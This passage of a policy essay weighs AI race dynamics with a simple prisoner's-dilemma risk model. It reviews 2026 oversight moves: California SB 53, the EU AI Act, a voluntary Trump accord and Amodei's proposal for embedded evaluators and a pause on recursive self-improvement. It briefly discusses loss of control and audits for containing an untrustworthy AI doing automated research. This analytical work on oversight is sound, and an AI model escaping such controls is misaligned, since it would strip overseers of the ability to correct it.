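The parallel with Germany is only partial. German scientists had no serious bomb programme, whereas Chinese companies do build advanced AI, and Axios describes their freely downloadable models as closing the gap. If Americans are misreading China, they are misjudging how fast it is moving and what its government wants. They also have much better evidence than Peierls had from German journals, since anyone can download and test many of the Chinese models. They cannot test what a Chinese company or the government keeps private, and people in Beijing face the same uncertainty about OpenAI.

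Amodei supports export controls on China and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is close to Frisch and Peierls's 1940 argument, but they did not have to account for a danger shared by all sides.

### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing no matter what the others do, but all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Whether that description is accurate depends on how large the risk is.

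Take two rivals. Winning the race is worth 1 to each of them, finishing level 0.5 and losing 0. A catastrophe strikes both and is worth −10, so it is ten times as far below losing as winning is above it. Each side that races adds a probability p of catastrophe, and a side that slows down adds none. If the other side slows down, racing instead of slowing changes the expected result by

(1 − p) − 10p − 0.5 = 0.5 − 11p

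If the other side races, the answer is nearly the same, and racing is the better choice only when p is below about 4.5 per cent. Below that figure the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, but above it each does better to slow down even if the other races.

Someone who puts the risk of their own programme at 10 per cent and races anyway must therefore think that the gap between losing and catastrophe is less than four times the gap between winning and losing. The alternative is to believe, as Amodei does, that taking part makes everyone else safer. He argues that a careful company can lead others to copy its safety practices, and so lower the total risk. The argument is coherent, but he admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

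With ignition, a second side that tested would have added no further danger. The excuse that "they will do it anyway" is weaker for AI, because a second reckless programme adds a danger of its own. If two independent programmes each carry a 10 per cent risk, the total risk is 19 per cent, and it falls to 10 per cent if one stops. But the two risks may not be independent. If both sides use similar training methods that fail for the same reason, the second programme adds less danger, which makes the case more like ignition.

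### Who can say stop

By late 2026, AI companies faced more outside review than the Manhattan Project did, though much of it was voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the incidents developers should identify and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that developers must assess and reduce. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate these models and restrict their sale under the EU's AI Act.

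In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September President Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month, signed an accord with six AI companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

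Amodei's essay of 30 November went further and proposed legislation with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their systems, submit to outside testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. These are outside experts who work inside the company with an employee's access, much as some bank supervisors do. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block training it judged too risky. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

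Embedded evaluators would supply some of what Ord found missing at Los Alamos, because they would be checking a system they had not built. Anthropic has begun working with some. But unless a law requires embedded evaluation, a company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement.

The waiting period is the closest thing in the plan to a stopping rule, and it is easier to justify than it seems if one takes the higher risk estimates seriously. Suppose that AI will one day prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, and that a 90-day wait delays this benefit by 90 days. The wait would then lead to about 7 million additional deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1,100. Someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent would need the wait to remove less than a hundredth of the risk, while someone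 who puts it at three in a million would not find the wait worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely.

Waiting only helps if somebody uses the time to look for problems and has the power to act on them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he didn't say what evidence would persuade it or what probability of disaster would be too high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out a similar gap in existing methods for containing an untrustworthy AI. They don't show a company when the risks of automated research have become excessive, and the paper proposes audits to do so.

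David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. According to Saunders's *AIPolitics 29* (2026), he had told Amodei in September to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for permission. In October he attacked a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the bill would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and so eventually apply to many start-ups.

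Sacks has a point about the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit covers more companies every year, and a rule meant for a few very large companies could become a burden on their smaller competitors. He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies at the frontier. His advice to slow down alone is less convincing, because it ignores the reason given in the July letter for government action, that competition prevents any one company from slowing down by itself. Anthropic may well benefit from regulation, but the plan would also let outsiders inspect Anthropic and let the government block its training, which a company seeking only an advantage would be unlikely to volunteer for.

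Congress had passed none of this by early December. A bipartisan House bill from July would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The Congress elected in November is more inclined toward strict rules, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any law would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.
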